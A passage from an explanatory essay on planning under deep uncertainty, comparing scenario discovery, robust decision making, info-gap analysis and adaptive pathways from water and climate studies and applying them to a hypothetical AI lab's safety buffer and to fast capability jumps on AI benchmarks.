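Each cut raises density and lowers coverage, and an analyst, rather than the algorithm, chooses which box in the sequence to use. The analyst also considers how easy the box is to understand, since one with limits on seven factors might fit the data well but be too complicated to interpret. Here a jump of 20 or more looks like a reasonable compromise.

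The cuts in this example are crude because each factor has only four or five values. With real data, analysts usually remove about 5 percent of the remaining cases at a time, which makes the method "patient". Halving the number of cases in the box takes about 14 cuts at 5 percent, but only two at 30 percent. With smaller cuts, one unlucky choice does less damage. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014), which sets out the algorithm formally, includes two further stages. In pasting, PRIM expands the finished box wherever it can do so without lowering the density. In covering, it sets aside the cases in the box and searches the rest for another box. Pasting seems to matter little in practice. *REDS* (2019), which proposes a variant of PRIM, leaves it out and reports experiments in which this made no significant difference.

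Coverage matters more for the lab. Outside the box of jumps of 20 or more, there are 40 cases, 7 of them failures. A second search finds a box with a 10-point jump, growth of at least 3 and an installation of at least 6 months, where the plan fails in five of six cases. Together, the two boxes contain 56 of the 58 failures, or 97 percent. The other two may still deserve a look. They have no jump, only fast growth and an eight-month installation, and one of them is the lab's own slow-installation scenario, which is probably the failure its engineers could most easily prevent.

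The boxes miss those cases partly because the real limit is sloped. The plan can survive only a smaller jump when installation is slower, and a box with sides parallel to the axes can only approximate this. Some versions of PRIM rotate the axes to fit the slope more closely, but the limits then apply to combinations of factors, which are harder to explain to the people who have to act on them.

Another common algorithm, CART, repeatedly splits the cases into two groups and presents the result as a decision tree. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often achieves better coverage and density than PRIM, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

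With many factors and few runs, an algorithm may also restrict a factor by chance. Uncertain Futures lists two checks. One is to repeat the analysis on different samples of the runs and see whether similar boxes result. The other is to estimate the probability that the algorithm would have restricted a given factor by chance. Both checks test the box against the simulation, so they can't show whether the simulation is right.

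### Revising the lab's plan

The lab could respond to these failures by building and testing most of the safeguard before the trigger, which would halve the installation time. The slow-installation scenario would then need 5 × 4 = 20 points, so a 30-point buffer would be enough. The jump scenario would still need 5 × 2 + 35 = 45 points, which is more than the buffer provides.

Across the 100 cases, preparation reduces failures from 58 to 45. All the remaining failures involve a jump of 20 points or more, so speeding up engineering further would help little. The lab needs either a wider buffer or a way to make large jumps less likely, such as training its models in smaller steps.

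Suppose preparation adds 1 to the loss in every case because it takes the engineers away from other work, and each point of buffer still adds 0.1. The lab can then compare five plans.

| Plan | Loss if the plan holds | Failures in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30-point buffer | 3 | 58 |
| 30-point buffer with preparation | 4 | 45 |
| 45-point buffer with preparation | 5.5 | 13 |
| 60-point buffer | 6 | 7 |
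| 60-point buffer with preparation | 7 | 0 |

The 45-point buffer with preparation was not among the lab's original options. It survives all four of the original scenarios, as the 60-point buffer does, and costs slightly less. But in the larger search it fails in 13 cases, compared with 7 for the 60-point buffer. Adding preparation to the 60-point buffer also covers the combination that the lab had missed, because preparation reduces the buffer needed there from 75 points to 55.

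Someone still has to decide whether eliminating the last few failures is worth another point of loss, but the table makes that decision easier to discuss. The table is also less sensitive than maximin to the 80-point jump, which would add one failure to every plan's total without changing the plans' order.

### A water agency in Southern California

David Groves, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. In 2005 the agency got slightly more than half of its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1 percent from recycling. It planned that by 2025 it would use 75 percent more groundwater and recycle more than six times as much water, about 70,000 acre-feet a year.

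The plan was sound by the usual standard. The planners had aimed to keep the chance of a shortage below 7 percent over 25 years, according to the Uncertain Futures summary of the RAND study. But they had assumed that the climate would not change.

RAND's team built a monthly simulation of the region's water supply and demand from 2005 to 2040, with help from agency staff and others at a series of workshops. Climate scientists combined projections from 21 global models. According to a RAND brief excerpted in VerdeXchange News' *RAND Releases Report*, summers were projected to be 0.1 to 2°C warmer by 2030. Winter rain and snow could rise by about 10 percent, but were more likely to fall, by up to 20 percent. The scientists turned the projections into hundreds of weather sequences for the area.

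The team varied eight assumptions, including the climate, how quickly the agency would complete its projects, how much rain would soak into the groundwater basin, how much water new housing would use, and how far climate change would reduce imports. For each combination, the researchers added the cost of supplying water to the cost of any shortages, which they priced at about two and a half times the current price of imported water. A plan failed if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, which VerdeXchange News misprints as $37.5 billion.

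The existing plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 cases. These were all cases in which rain and snow declined, so 60 percent is not an estimate of how likely the plan was to fail. Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely when three conditions occurred together: a large decline in precipitation, a large effect of climate change on imports, and less water naturally seeping into the groundwater basin. The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter.

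The researchers then tested eight revised plans. Four added measures at once and never changed again. The other four added some measures at once and the rest only if the agency's reserves, averaged over five years, fell below a trigger level. Allowing the existing plan to respond in this way, with more water efficiency and storm water capture, reduced failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every measure immediately prevented almost all the failures.

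The search also helped to distinguish between measures that sound alike, where an agency preparing for "drought" in general could easily have chosen the wrong one. An expanded scheme for dry years would shorten temporary shortages but would not help if precipitation kept declining. Capturing storm water and refilling the groundwater basin with recycled water helped in most climates.

The Uncertain Futures summary also describes the opposite failure. In wet futures where recycling succeeded, the plan produced more water than anyone needed, and customers paid for the excess. Worst-case testing would have drawn little attention to this, because nobody runs out of water in those futures.

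The agency has used the results to explain the benefits of its plan to local partners and to argue for the more ambitious measures. It expected many local sources to be cheaper than imports, so acting early would reduce both its costs and its vulnerability. It therefore had less need to settle how likely the dry futures were. The main obstacles were limited staff time and political goodwill. The choice will seldom be this easy for a frontier developer whose precaution means months of delay.

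### Whether the search is neutral

In this approach, someone has to choose the range for each factor, and that choice can change the conclusions. Even so, defenders sometimes call the approach "scenario-neutral" because it gives no future more weight than another.

The lab's search included jumps of up to 40 points. Preparation rescued 13 of the 58 failures, or 22 percent, which makes it look like a minor improvement. If the staff had stopped at jumps of 20 points, there would have been 60 cases and 18 failures, and preparation would have rescued the same 13, or 72 percent. A manager who saw only the percentages might fund or cancel the work depending on the largest jump the staff had tested.

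Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, tested how much this matters on a real river. They studied the upper Colorado basin, where hundreds of people and organisations hold rights to water. Under the law of prior appropriation, those with the oldest rights take their water first in a shortage. The researchers examined what drove each user's shortages under four sets of conditions:

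- neutral samples centred on the recent historical record
- scenarios based on climate projections
- scenarios based on reconstructions of the river's flow before modern measurements
- neutral samples wide enough to span the other three sets

They used variance-based sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of the variation in the results comes from each factor. The answer depends directly on the ranges. Suppose a shortage is simply the sum of two independent factors, and each is equally likely to take any value within its range. If the ranges have widths *w*₁ and *w*₂, then

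share of the variation due to factor 1 = *w*₁² ÷ (*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

When the two factors have equal ranges, each accounts for half the variation. If an analyst doubles the width of one range, that factor's share rises to 80 percent, although nothing about the river has changed.

Quinn and colleagues found that the sets led to different conclusions about which factors mattered most and which users were most secure. According to a summary in Eos, an Earth science magazine, both the pattern of shortages among users and the choice of what to monitor could vary starkly. This matters because planners use such results to decide which warning signs to watch. An agency might spend years carefully measuring snowfall because its analysts happened to give snowfall a wide range.

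The fourth set is the obvious response to the complaint about ranges because it covers everything the others do. But a very wide range gives extreme conditions as much weight as ordinary ones, so it also affects which factors appear to matter.

Quinn and colleagues also criticise the assumption that the factors are independent. On a river, heat can both reduce the flow and increase farmers' demand. Sampling the two independently produces too many hot years with low demand and too few with both low flow and high demand. The lab's grid has a similar flaw. It counts a 40-point jump with a two-month installation as one case among a hundred, although a jump of that size could delay the safeguard. Preparation would then help less than the table suggests, because the engineers would have prepared for a weaker model.

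A good average across users can hide poor results for some of them. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (Reed, 2020) reports work showing that holders of senior rights are not always safer from shortages, and that neighbouring farmers with similar rights can face very different threats. The equivalent in a safety plan might be a safeguard with a respectable average result that protects well against outsiders but hardly at all against contractors.

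Quinn and colleagues recommend running the analysis under several competing hypotheses about the future, because nobody knows which is the most plausible. Hadjimichael, Quinn and Reed (2021), in *Evaluating the consistency of inferred multi-actor vulnerabilities to agricultural water shortages*, call these "rival framings". A lab could search once with small jumps, once with large ones, and once assuming that every jump slows the installation. If preparation looked worthwhile each time, the staff could rely on that result more than on any of the percentages. If it looked worthwhile only in the first search, they would know that their decision depended on the size of the jump. In later work on the same basin, *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems*, Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues (2024) go a little further, trying different measures of harm and kinds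 of drought before they select storylines for planners to use.

The objection is much stronger against rankings and percentages than against individual failures. A 30-point buffer fails in the jump scenario whether the lab tests 60 other cases or 6,000. A range that is too narrow is a more serious problem, because the analysts may never see the failure. This is some reason to make the first search wide, as long as nobody treats the share of failing cases as a probability.

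### Bringing in the odds last

For planners who still want a probability in the end, decision scaling provides one without letting it determine which conditions they examine. Casey Brown and colleagues described the method in 2012, using a city's water supply as their example. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* groups it with Robust Decision Making, info-gap analysis and adaptive pathways as methods that use models to explore what could happen.

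Traditional studies work in the reverse order. Researchers start with projections from global climate models, adjust them to the local area and see what happens to the water system. *Bridging the Gap Between Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up Climate Vulnerability Assessments* (Kucharski, Steinschneider and colleagues, 2024) calls this a top-down study. If none of the projections is dry enough to cause a shortage, the planners never find out how close the system came to one.

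Brown and colleagues first ask the people who run the system what result they could not accept. They then change the temperature and rainfall step by step, simulate the system under each combination, and fit a function that predicts its performance in any climate. They use this function to map the climates in which the system would fail. They use climate models only after that, to estimate how likely those climates are.

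In a hypothetical example, a city's reservoir fails if rainfall drops by more than 8 percent. If 12 of 40 climate projections show a larger drop, the estimated chance of failure is 30 percent. If a new generation of climate models puts 18 of 40 projections past that threshold, the estimate rises to 45 percent. The city does not have to simulate its reservoir again, because the 8 percent threshold has not changed.

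Those percentages may be unreliable because climate models share assumptions and even computer code, so the 40 projections are not independent and could all be wrong in the same direction. The map does not have this problem. If the most likely change in the models falls just short of the line, a sensible city would worry even if the official chance of failure was low.

The lab can follow the same order, using its staff's judgement instead of climate models. It already knows that preparation protects the 30-point buffer against slow installation. Preparation adds 1 to the loss and prevents a loss of 20, so it is worthwhile if the probability of slow installation is above 5 percent. That probability is 5 percent under one of the staff's two sets of odds and 10 percent under the other, so preparation leaves the expected loss unchanged under the first set and reduces it under the second.

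The 45-point buffer with preparation, which came out of the search, survives all four original scenarios, so its expected loss is 5.5 under both sets of odds. The 30-point buffer alone has expected losses of 5 and 7, and the 60-point buffer has an expected loss of 6 under both sets. None of the five plans beats the 45-point plan by more than half a point under either set, so the staff could choose it without settling their disagreement. If forecasters changed their minds about the pace of AI, the lab would have to update the odds, but it would still know which conditions its plan could survive.

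## What comparisons in water and climate planning found

In the example lab, the three methods led to three different plans, but the numbers were invented. If the methods usually agreed on realistic problems, a company would not need to worry much about which one it used. Researchers have compared them in simulations of a polluted lake, the world's climate and economy, and a large airport.

### A town and its lake

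Several of these comparisons use the Lake Problem, a hypothetical case in which a small town beside a clear lake wants to grow. Growth will send more phosphorus into the water. Past some level of phosphorus, the lake can suddenly turn cloudy, with a lot of plant growth and few species, and it may stay cloudy even if the town then pollutes less. The residents don't know where that threshold is, and they disagree about how much growth they would give up to keep the lake clear. Pollution will also be hard to cut once they have issued permits and put up buildings.

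Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, turned this story into a simple computer model. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for a university course, sets out the equations. Each year,

phosphorus next year = 0.2 × phosphorus this year + natural inflow + the town's pollution

The natural inflow of phosphorus averages 0.1. Once the lake is past its threshold, it also recycles 0.25 into the water every year, which makes the lake hard to clean up.

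If the town releases the same amount every year, the phosphorus in a clear lake settles at (0.1 + pollution) ÷ 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the lake therefore stays clear as long as the town releases less than 0.3 a year. If the town goes over that and the lake turns cloudy, it has to cut its pollution below 0.05 to make the water clear again. With a threshold of 0.3, even stopping all pollution would not be enough. (These figures leave out the yearly variation in the natural inflow.)

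The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it releases, because pollution comes with growth, and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy. One cloudy year therefore cancels the gains from about 33 years of releasing 0.3 units a year.

A plan for the lake sets how much the town pollutes at first, how fast it lets pollution rise, and how large a safety margin it keeps below its estimate of the threshold. The margin serves the same purpose as the lab's buffer. The town revises its estimate as it takes measurements, but the measurements are accurate only when the lake is already close to the threshold.

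### When a robust plan beats the best guess

Lempert and Collins compared maximising expected utility, which weights how much people value each result by its probability, with following the precautionary principle and with looking for a robust plan. They defined a robust plan in three ways: one that gives up some of its best performance to depend less on assumptions, one that does well enough over a wide range of futures, and one that keeps options open.

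The three definitions of robustness led to similar plans. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust plan may be better than the one with the highest expected utility if the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has a wide enough range of options. They also thought the robust approaches kept the spirit of the precautionary principle while fixing some of its shortcomings.

In the course exercise on deep uncertainty, scientists who have studied neighbouring lakes think the town's threshold is probably around 0.8, and they put the chance that it is below 0.5 at only about 2 percent. If the town fully trusts them, its best plan is to start with pollution of 0.31 and let it rise by up to 0.027 a year. ENGS 199.20 compares this with a much more cautious plan that starts at 0.01 and rises by at most 0.01 a year.

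If the true threshold is 0.9, the trusting plan is worth 15 to the town over a hundred years, after discounting, and the cautious plan is worth 7. If the true threshold is 0.3, the trusting plan loses 311 and the cautious plan loses 17. The regret from choosing the wrong plan is therefore about 293 for the trusting plan and about 8 for the cautious plan. If these were the only two possible thresholds, the town should choose the trusting plan only if it were at least about 97 percent sure that the true threshold was 0.9.

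These figures are rough. The course's instructor could not fully reproduce the original results, partly because of errors in the published article, and had to guess the cautious plan's settings from a graph. But the gap between 293 and 8 is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

A defender of probability weighting could accept all of this and reply that the town used the wrong odds. If the residents have a 5 percent doubt about the scientists' estimate, they should include that doubt in the calculation, and the cautious plan would then have the higher expected utility too. This is a good reply, but planners often use the experts' distribution without adjusting it, and the robust approaches require them to consider what happens if it is wrong.

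Pannell (2012), in *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, raises a related objection. When a manager doesn't know where a threshold lies, each small increase in pollution makes disaster only slightly more likely, so the manager should not act as if the next increase would cause it. For example, if the phosphorus level at which a lake turns cloudy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, each increase of 0.06 within that range adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a cloudy lake.

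That is correct for a town that trusts its odds, but how steeply the risk rises with phosphorus depends on those odds. Letting phosphorus rise from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 33 percentage points to the risk if all thresholds in the range are equally likely, but about 2 points on the scientists' estimate. A town that can't choose between those two sets of odds doesn't know whether the extra phosphorus would add a lot of risk or very little.

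The other condition, having a wide range of options, is easy to overlook. The example lab found its 45-point plan only because its engineers had thought of building the safeguard in advance. A lab that can choose only between a narrow buffer and a very wide one may have no plan that does reasonably well in every scenario, in which case it would have to argue about the odds again.

### What caution costs on average

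A robust plan gives up some average performance. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) estimated how much a robust climate policy gives up. They used DICE, an economic model that balances the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions against the damage from warming, and added a threshold beyond which a major circulation of water in the North Atlantic shuts down for good.

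They varied four things: how much the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide, how quickly the economy becomes less dependent on carbon, how much damage a shutdown of the circulation would do, and whether it is sensitive to warming at all. They used eleven values for each of the first three and two for the last, which made 2,662 futures, and treated them all as equally likely.

One of their rules mixes probability weighting with concern for the worst cases:

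score = β × average over all futures + (1 − β) × average over the worst 1 percent

β is the planner's confidence in the probabilities. A planner with β = 1 uses ordinary probability weighting, and one with β = 0 considers only the worst 1 percent of futures. McInerney and colleagues used the average of that 1 percent, which stabilizes as samples are added, rather than the single worst future. The single worst future kept getting worse with more samples, so the advice would have depended on when they stopped. Maximin had a similar weakness in the example lab, where adding one scenario changed the choice of buffer.

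The choice of rule made a big difference to the policy. A planner with full confidence in the probabilities would cut emissions by around 15 percent in 2015 and 40 percent by 2100, while one with no confidence would cut them by more than 20 percent in 2015 and around 80 percent by 2100.

The planner's confidence made much less difference to average welfare than to welfare in the worst cases. McInerney and colleagues put their results on a scale where 0 is the worst outcome if nobody cuts emissions and 100 is the best. On their graph, the average over all futures stays between about 86 and 89 at every level of confidence, while the average of the worst 1 percent ranges from roughly 45 to 65. The planner can therefore gain many points in the worst cases while losing at most about three points on average.

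With 20 percent of the weight on the worst cases, their average was already around 62. Beyond that, the planner gives up a lot of average performance for very little extra protection. The example lab faces a similar trade-off. Under its first set of odds, the 60-point buffer does slightly worse than the 30-point buffer on average but much better in the worst case.

McInerney and colleagues also tried a rule called safety first, which chooses the plan with the best average among those that keep the worst 1 percent above a set floor. It led to practically the same policies as the first rule. The policies depended on how much protection the planner wanted, which either rule could provide.

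Their results also show that a single vivid scenario can mislead planners. Under ordinary probability weighting, the ocean threshold and the other uncertainties together changed the recommended cuts by only a few percentage points by 2100. Most of the worst futures were bad mainly because the planet warmed strongly in response to carbon dioxide. A planner who tested policies only against a shutdown of the ocean circulation would have missed this larger danger.

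The value of further research also depended on the rule. For a planner who wanted moderate protection, learning in 2075 whether the circulation is sensitive to warming was worth about 20 percent of the world's 2005 economic output, or some $12 trillion. It was worth far less to planners at either extreme, because those who relied fully on the probabilities were not very worried about the circulation, and those who considered only the worst cases would make deep cuts whatever scientists found.

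It would be unwise to assume that the trade-off of three points for twenty holds in another field. DICE is a simple model, and McInerney and colleagues warn that even another climate threshold, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, might give different results. They decline to say which rule is best because they regard that as a value judgement for the decision-maker. Their work shows that protection against the worst cases can require only a small sacrifice, and that a planner can calculate the sacrifice before deciding how much protection to seek.

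### Two methods with the same futures

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, compared two methods that both look for robust plans: Robust Decision Making and info-gap analysis, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed. In info-gap analysis, planners begin with their best estimate and ask how wrong it could be before the plan no longer meets its target. The most robust plan is the one that can tolerate the largest error:

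robustness of plan *a* = the largest *h* for which *L*(*a*, *s*) stays within the acceptable limit in every scenario *s* no further than *h* from the best estimate

The example lab's best estimate might be growth of 2 points a month, a four-month installation and no jump. If the staff are unsure only about the jump, the 30-point buffer can absorb a jump of up to 22 points, because ordinary growth during the installation uses the other 8.

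Hall and colleagues applied both methods to paths for greenhouse gas emissions, again with an uncertain climate threshold. They found the recommendations "similar but not identical". The methods differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains and losses and handle imprecise probabilities.

This is some evidence that a planner need not worry much about which robust method to use, but it isn't strong. Both analyses used results from the same climate model and the same set of futures, so they weren't independent. Lempert also co-authored all three studies discussed so far and helped develop Robust Decision Making.

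The sharpest criticism came from the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, who reviewed a draft of the article. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), he calls info-gap analysis a "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that it tests a plan only near the best estimate. If the uncertainty is severe, that estimate may be little better than a wild guess, and there is no reason to expect the truth to be close to it.

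The lab can check whether this matters by comparing its 30-point buffer with a 25-point buffer plus preparation, which halves the installation time.

| Plan | Largest jump it survives if growth is 2 | Largest jump it survives if growth is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-point buffer | 22 | 10 |
| 25-point buffer with preparation | 21 | 15 |

If the staff started from an estimated growth of 2 points a month, they would conclude that the 30-point buffer is slightly more robust to jumps. If growth is actually 5 points a month, the other plan is clearly better. They would have spotted this if they had also varied growth widely.

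Some info-gap users have answered the objection by assuming that the truth is more likely to be near the estimate than far from it. Sniedovich notes that Hall made such assumptions in two earlier papers. The assumption is reasonable for a well-measured river, for example, but it is a judgement about likelihood, which info-gap analysis was supposed to do without. Sniedovich also points out that the draft dealt with only four strategies and 2,662 futures, so the researchers could have checked every strategy in every future. That seems right for a problem of this size, and the example lab did the same with its 100 cases.

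### Changing the scenarios and keeping the plans

These studies mostly varied the rule for judging a plan, but McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) varied the scenarios in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*. They noted that others had often remarked on the influence of scenario choice, but nobody had a general way to measure it.

They used the lake example again and recorded three results over a hundred years: the highest level of phosphorus, the share of time the lake stayed below its threshold (which they call reliability), and the economic benefit to the town. Five inputs were uncertain, including how much phosphorus flows in naturally and how fast the lake removes it. A search algorithm produced 4,611 candidate plans for the town's pollution, each balancing the three results differently.

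McPhail and colleagues then generated 18,000 scenarios and grouped them into 300 sets of 20 to 100. They spread the scenarios over the range of possible conditions in three ways.

- Diverse sets cluster around four very different futures, much as climate researchers run many models for each of a few emissions paths.
- Targeted sets run in a line from the best conditions to the worst, for example by pairing the lowest water supply with the highest demand.
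- Uniform sets cover the whole range evenly.

Testing every plan in every scenario, with three results per test, produced almost 249 million values. The researchers condensed these into robustness scores using eleven measures, including maximin, minimax regret, the plain average, and the share of scenarios in which a plan performs acceptably.

The way the scenarios were spread had a large effect on the scores. Switching from one kind of set to another often changed the same plan's score by more than 10 percent. Uniform and targeted sets gave fairly similar scores because both contain the full range of good and bad conditions. The diverse sets differed more, since a few clusters can miss some kinds of outcome.

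Scores changed most for phosphorus and reliability, which depend on whether the lake crosses its threshold. A small change to a scenario can determine whether the lake ends up clear or cloudy, but it changes the economic benefit only slightly. The number of scenarios usually mattered much less than how they were spread, so an analyst with 20 badly spread scenarios could not expect to fix the problem by adding 80 more spread the same way.

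The ranking of the plans was far more stable. McPhail and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of plans and checks whether both sets of scenarios put them in the same order. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was moderate to high for most of the measures. A harsher set of scenarios generally lowered the scores without changing how the plans ranked.

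Three measures, however, sometimes ranked the plans quite differently when the scenarios changed. These measures were based on the shape of the distribution of results rather than on its average or extremes, and they had also differed from the others in the group's earlier comparison of robustness measures. Rankings by the best possible reliability were also unstable, but only because almost every plan scored 100 percent under good enough conditions, so a plan that slipped to 99 percent fell behind many others.

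McPhail and colleagues conclude that, for the stylised lake they studied, planners would reach similar decisions whichever way they spread the scenarios. They warn that the specific results probably apply only to this case, and recommend further tests with real decision-makers and smaller sets of plans.

The correlation can also be almost perfect even when a different plan comes first. The 4,611 plans form more than ten million pairs, and swapping the two best plans changes the order of only one pair. This is harmless if the top plans are nearly equal, as they may well be among so many, but a town that has to choose one plan might want to look at the top of the list separately.

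### When the ranking changes

McPhail and colleagues cite a case, from research on Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which the choice of scenarios reversed the decision. *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) compared a fixed plan with an adaptive one over thirty years. Under the fixed plan, the airport opens a new runway in 2020 and moves up to 70,000 flights a year to two smaller airports, whether or not demand grows as expected. Under the adaptive plan, it prepares for both steps but waits for a trigger before taking either. For example, it starts work on the runway once traffic passes 450,000 flights a year, and the runway opens five years later.

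They ran each plan 2,000 times, using 40 combinations of conditions with 50 random paths for demand in each. The adaptive plan generally had a narrower range of results. After thirty years, the area exposed to heavy noise ranged from 6.7 to 37.8 square kilometres under the adaptive plan and from 2.4 to 44.2 under the fixed one. The adaptive plan did worse on one measure, the number of flights turned away. Because it limits flights when noise increases, it could turn away up to about 950,000, compared with 540,000 for the fixed plan.

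In a later version of the study, published in 2012, the researchers varied the range of future demand. McPhail and colleagues report that the fixed plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range, and the adaptive plan did better when they covered a wide one. This makes sense because a plan that fits the forecast has an advantage if the forecast is roughly right, but a flexible plan can adjust when demand is far from it.

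Kwakkel and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat biased against the fixed plan. Nobody in their simulation ever revises it, whereas a real airport would probably revise its plan if demand collapsed. They also left out costs, but argue that including them would not have changed their conclusion.

The airport and lake results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. The lake researchers spread scenarios in three ways within the same outer limits, while the airport researchers moved the limits. An analyst might therefore have some freedom in how to spread scenarios within a range, but much less in how wide to make it.

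Scenarios can also affect which plans are found in the first place. All the candidate plans for the lake came from a search based on a single reference scenario, so McPhail and colleagues tested whether different scenarios would change the ranking of those plans, but not whether searching under different scenarios would have produced other plans. Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022) studied this second question in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*. They ran computer searches for robust designs for managing reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, using different groups of climate scenarios, and the resulting designs differed in important ways.

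Geressu and colleagues explain that most robustness measures are sensitive to the scenarios in which a system does badly, so a few unfavourable climate projections can strongly influence the design. This matters most when the people involved disagree about which projections to believe. For the example lab, the largest jump on the list would influence which safeguards its engineers think of building, as well as which looks best afterwards.

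### Passing a test or winning a comparison

None of these studies was about AI, so any lesson for safety plans is an inference. A water agency usually wants to know which of several plans is best, so it can use unreliable scores as long as they rank the plans correctly. But AI developers and regulators mostly want to know whether one company's safety plan is good enough, and that depends on the score itself.

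The table shows this difference for the five plans from the lab's search, comparing their results in the full search with those in the narrower one that stops at jumps of 20 points.

| Plan | Cases it survives, jumps up to 40 | Cases it survives, jumps up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-point buffer | 42% | 70% |
| 30-point buffer with preparation | 55% | 92% |
| 45-point buffer with preparation | 87% | 100% |
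| 60-point buffer | 93% | 100% |
| 60-point buffer with preparation | 100% | 100% |

The plans rank in the same order in both tests, except that three of them tie in the easier one. A manager deciding whether preparation is worth adding to the 30-point buffer would get the same answer from either column. But if a regulator required a plan to survive 90 percent of cases, two plans would pass in the first column and four in the second. The 30-point buffer with preparation would go from a clear failure to a pass, even though the plan is the same.

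Scores for safety plans would probably be unstable for the same reason the lake's were. A small change in a scenario can decide whether the safeguard is ready before the model reaches the danger level. If a developer said its plan survives 92 percent of scenarios, that would therefore mean little unless it also published the scenarios. A regulator also could not compare that figure with another company's 87 percent, since the second company might have a better plan but have tested it against harder scenarios.

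Rankings still matter when a company's staff choose between a wider buffer and earlier work on a safeguard. The lake study gives them some reason to trust such a comparison, provided they run all the options through the same scenarios, but the airport study is a reason to repeat it with a wider range before they commit.

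## What fast capability jumps change

Under Schiphol's adaptive plan, the airport could wait until traffic reached 450,000 flights a year because it would still have time to build its runway. Water planners can usually wait too. Rivers vary a lot from year to year, but the factors that determine whether a plan keeps working, such as population, farming and climate, mostly change over decades. A frontier AI developer may have only months to respond, and after a jump in capability it may have no time at all.

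### Plans that wait for a signal

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) turned this kind of waiting into a method. Planners define success in numbers, work out the conditions under which each possible action would no longer be enough, and estimate when those conditions might arrive, known as the action's sell-by date. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

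The planners then join the actions into sequences, or pathways, in which a new action takes over when the last one expires. They draw these like a metro map, with stations where one can change lines. They also choose signposts, which are the things they will keep measuring, and decide which value of each should trigger the next action. Since most actions take time to carry out, the trigger has to come early enough:

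latest date for the trigger = sell-by date − time needed to carry out the next action

The gap between the two dates does the same job as the lab's buffer, but in years instead of points.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry spells. They wanted a plan that would prevent floods for a century, keep water shortages to about one year in ten and do no harm to nature. They estimated that the existing arrangements would be enough for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add another 10. Raising the lake's level slightly, within what the existing infrastructure could handle, would be enough until the 2050s. Raising it much more would be enough beyond 2100 but would require new infrastructure and damage shallow-water habitats.

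They planned to begin with more efficient water use, which people with quite different political views could support. The government would not need the large rise before about 2080, so for now it would only restrict building outside the dikes to keep that option open. It could then adapt sluices and dams when they needed maintenance anyway.

New model results later suggested that the existing arrangements might last 50 years instead of 30. The 20-year error did little harm because the planners still had decades to notice and adjust. They need much of that time. According to ClimateChangePost, the Dutch took about half a century to complete the defences they began after the North Sea flood of 1953.

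The sell-by dates also depend on Haasnoot and colleagues' assumption that the climate and the economy would change in a straight line. They warn, too, that some signposts are poor. Peak river flows vary so much naturally that a trend may be visible only after many years, whereas planners can easily follow land use, population and sea level.

The Dutch prepare for sudden events in advance rather than relying on signposts. The law sets a safety standard for each protected area, such as a critical water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,250, and the dikes have to be in place before the storm. So a planner has to know whether a danger will build up slowly, like the sea level, or arrive suddenly, like a storm surge.

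### Two tests on which AI improved quickly

Some AI test scores have risen very fast. In March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

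The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a top score of 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

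Scores from only two dates can't show whether a capability grew quickly or jumped. If the ARC-AGI-3 score rose evenly, it gained about 9 points a month. If a lab's own test rose at that rate and the lab needed four months to install its safeguard, it would need a buffer of about 35 points. If the whole rise came with a single new model, the lab would need about 70 points for the jump alone. There is some evidence of a jump on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's comparison puts two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 percent, so roughly half of the 13-month rise lies between Fable 5.2 and models that people were already using that autumn.

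A score can also jump when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a freelance project has 20 steps and the client rejects it if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 83 percent of the time completes about 2 percent of such projects. At 96 percent per step, it completes about 44 percent. A researcher measuring single steps would report steady improvement, while the client would see a useless tool become fairly good.

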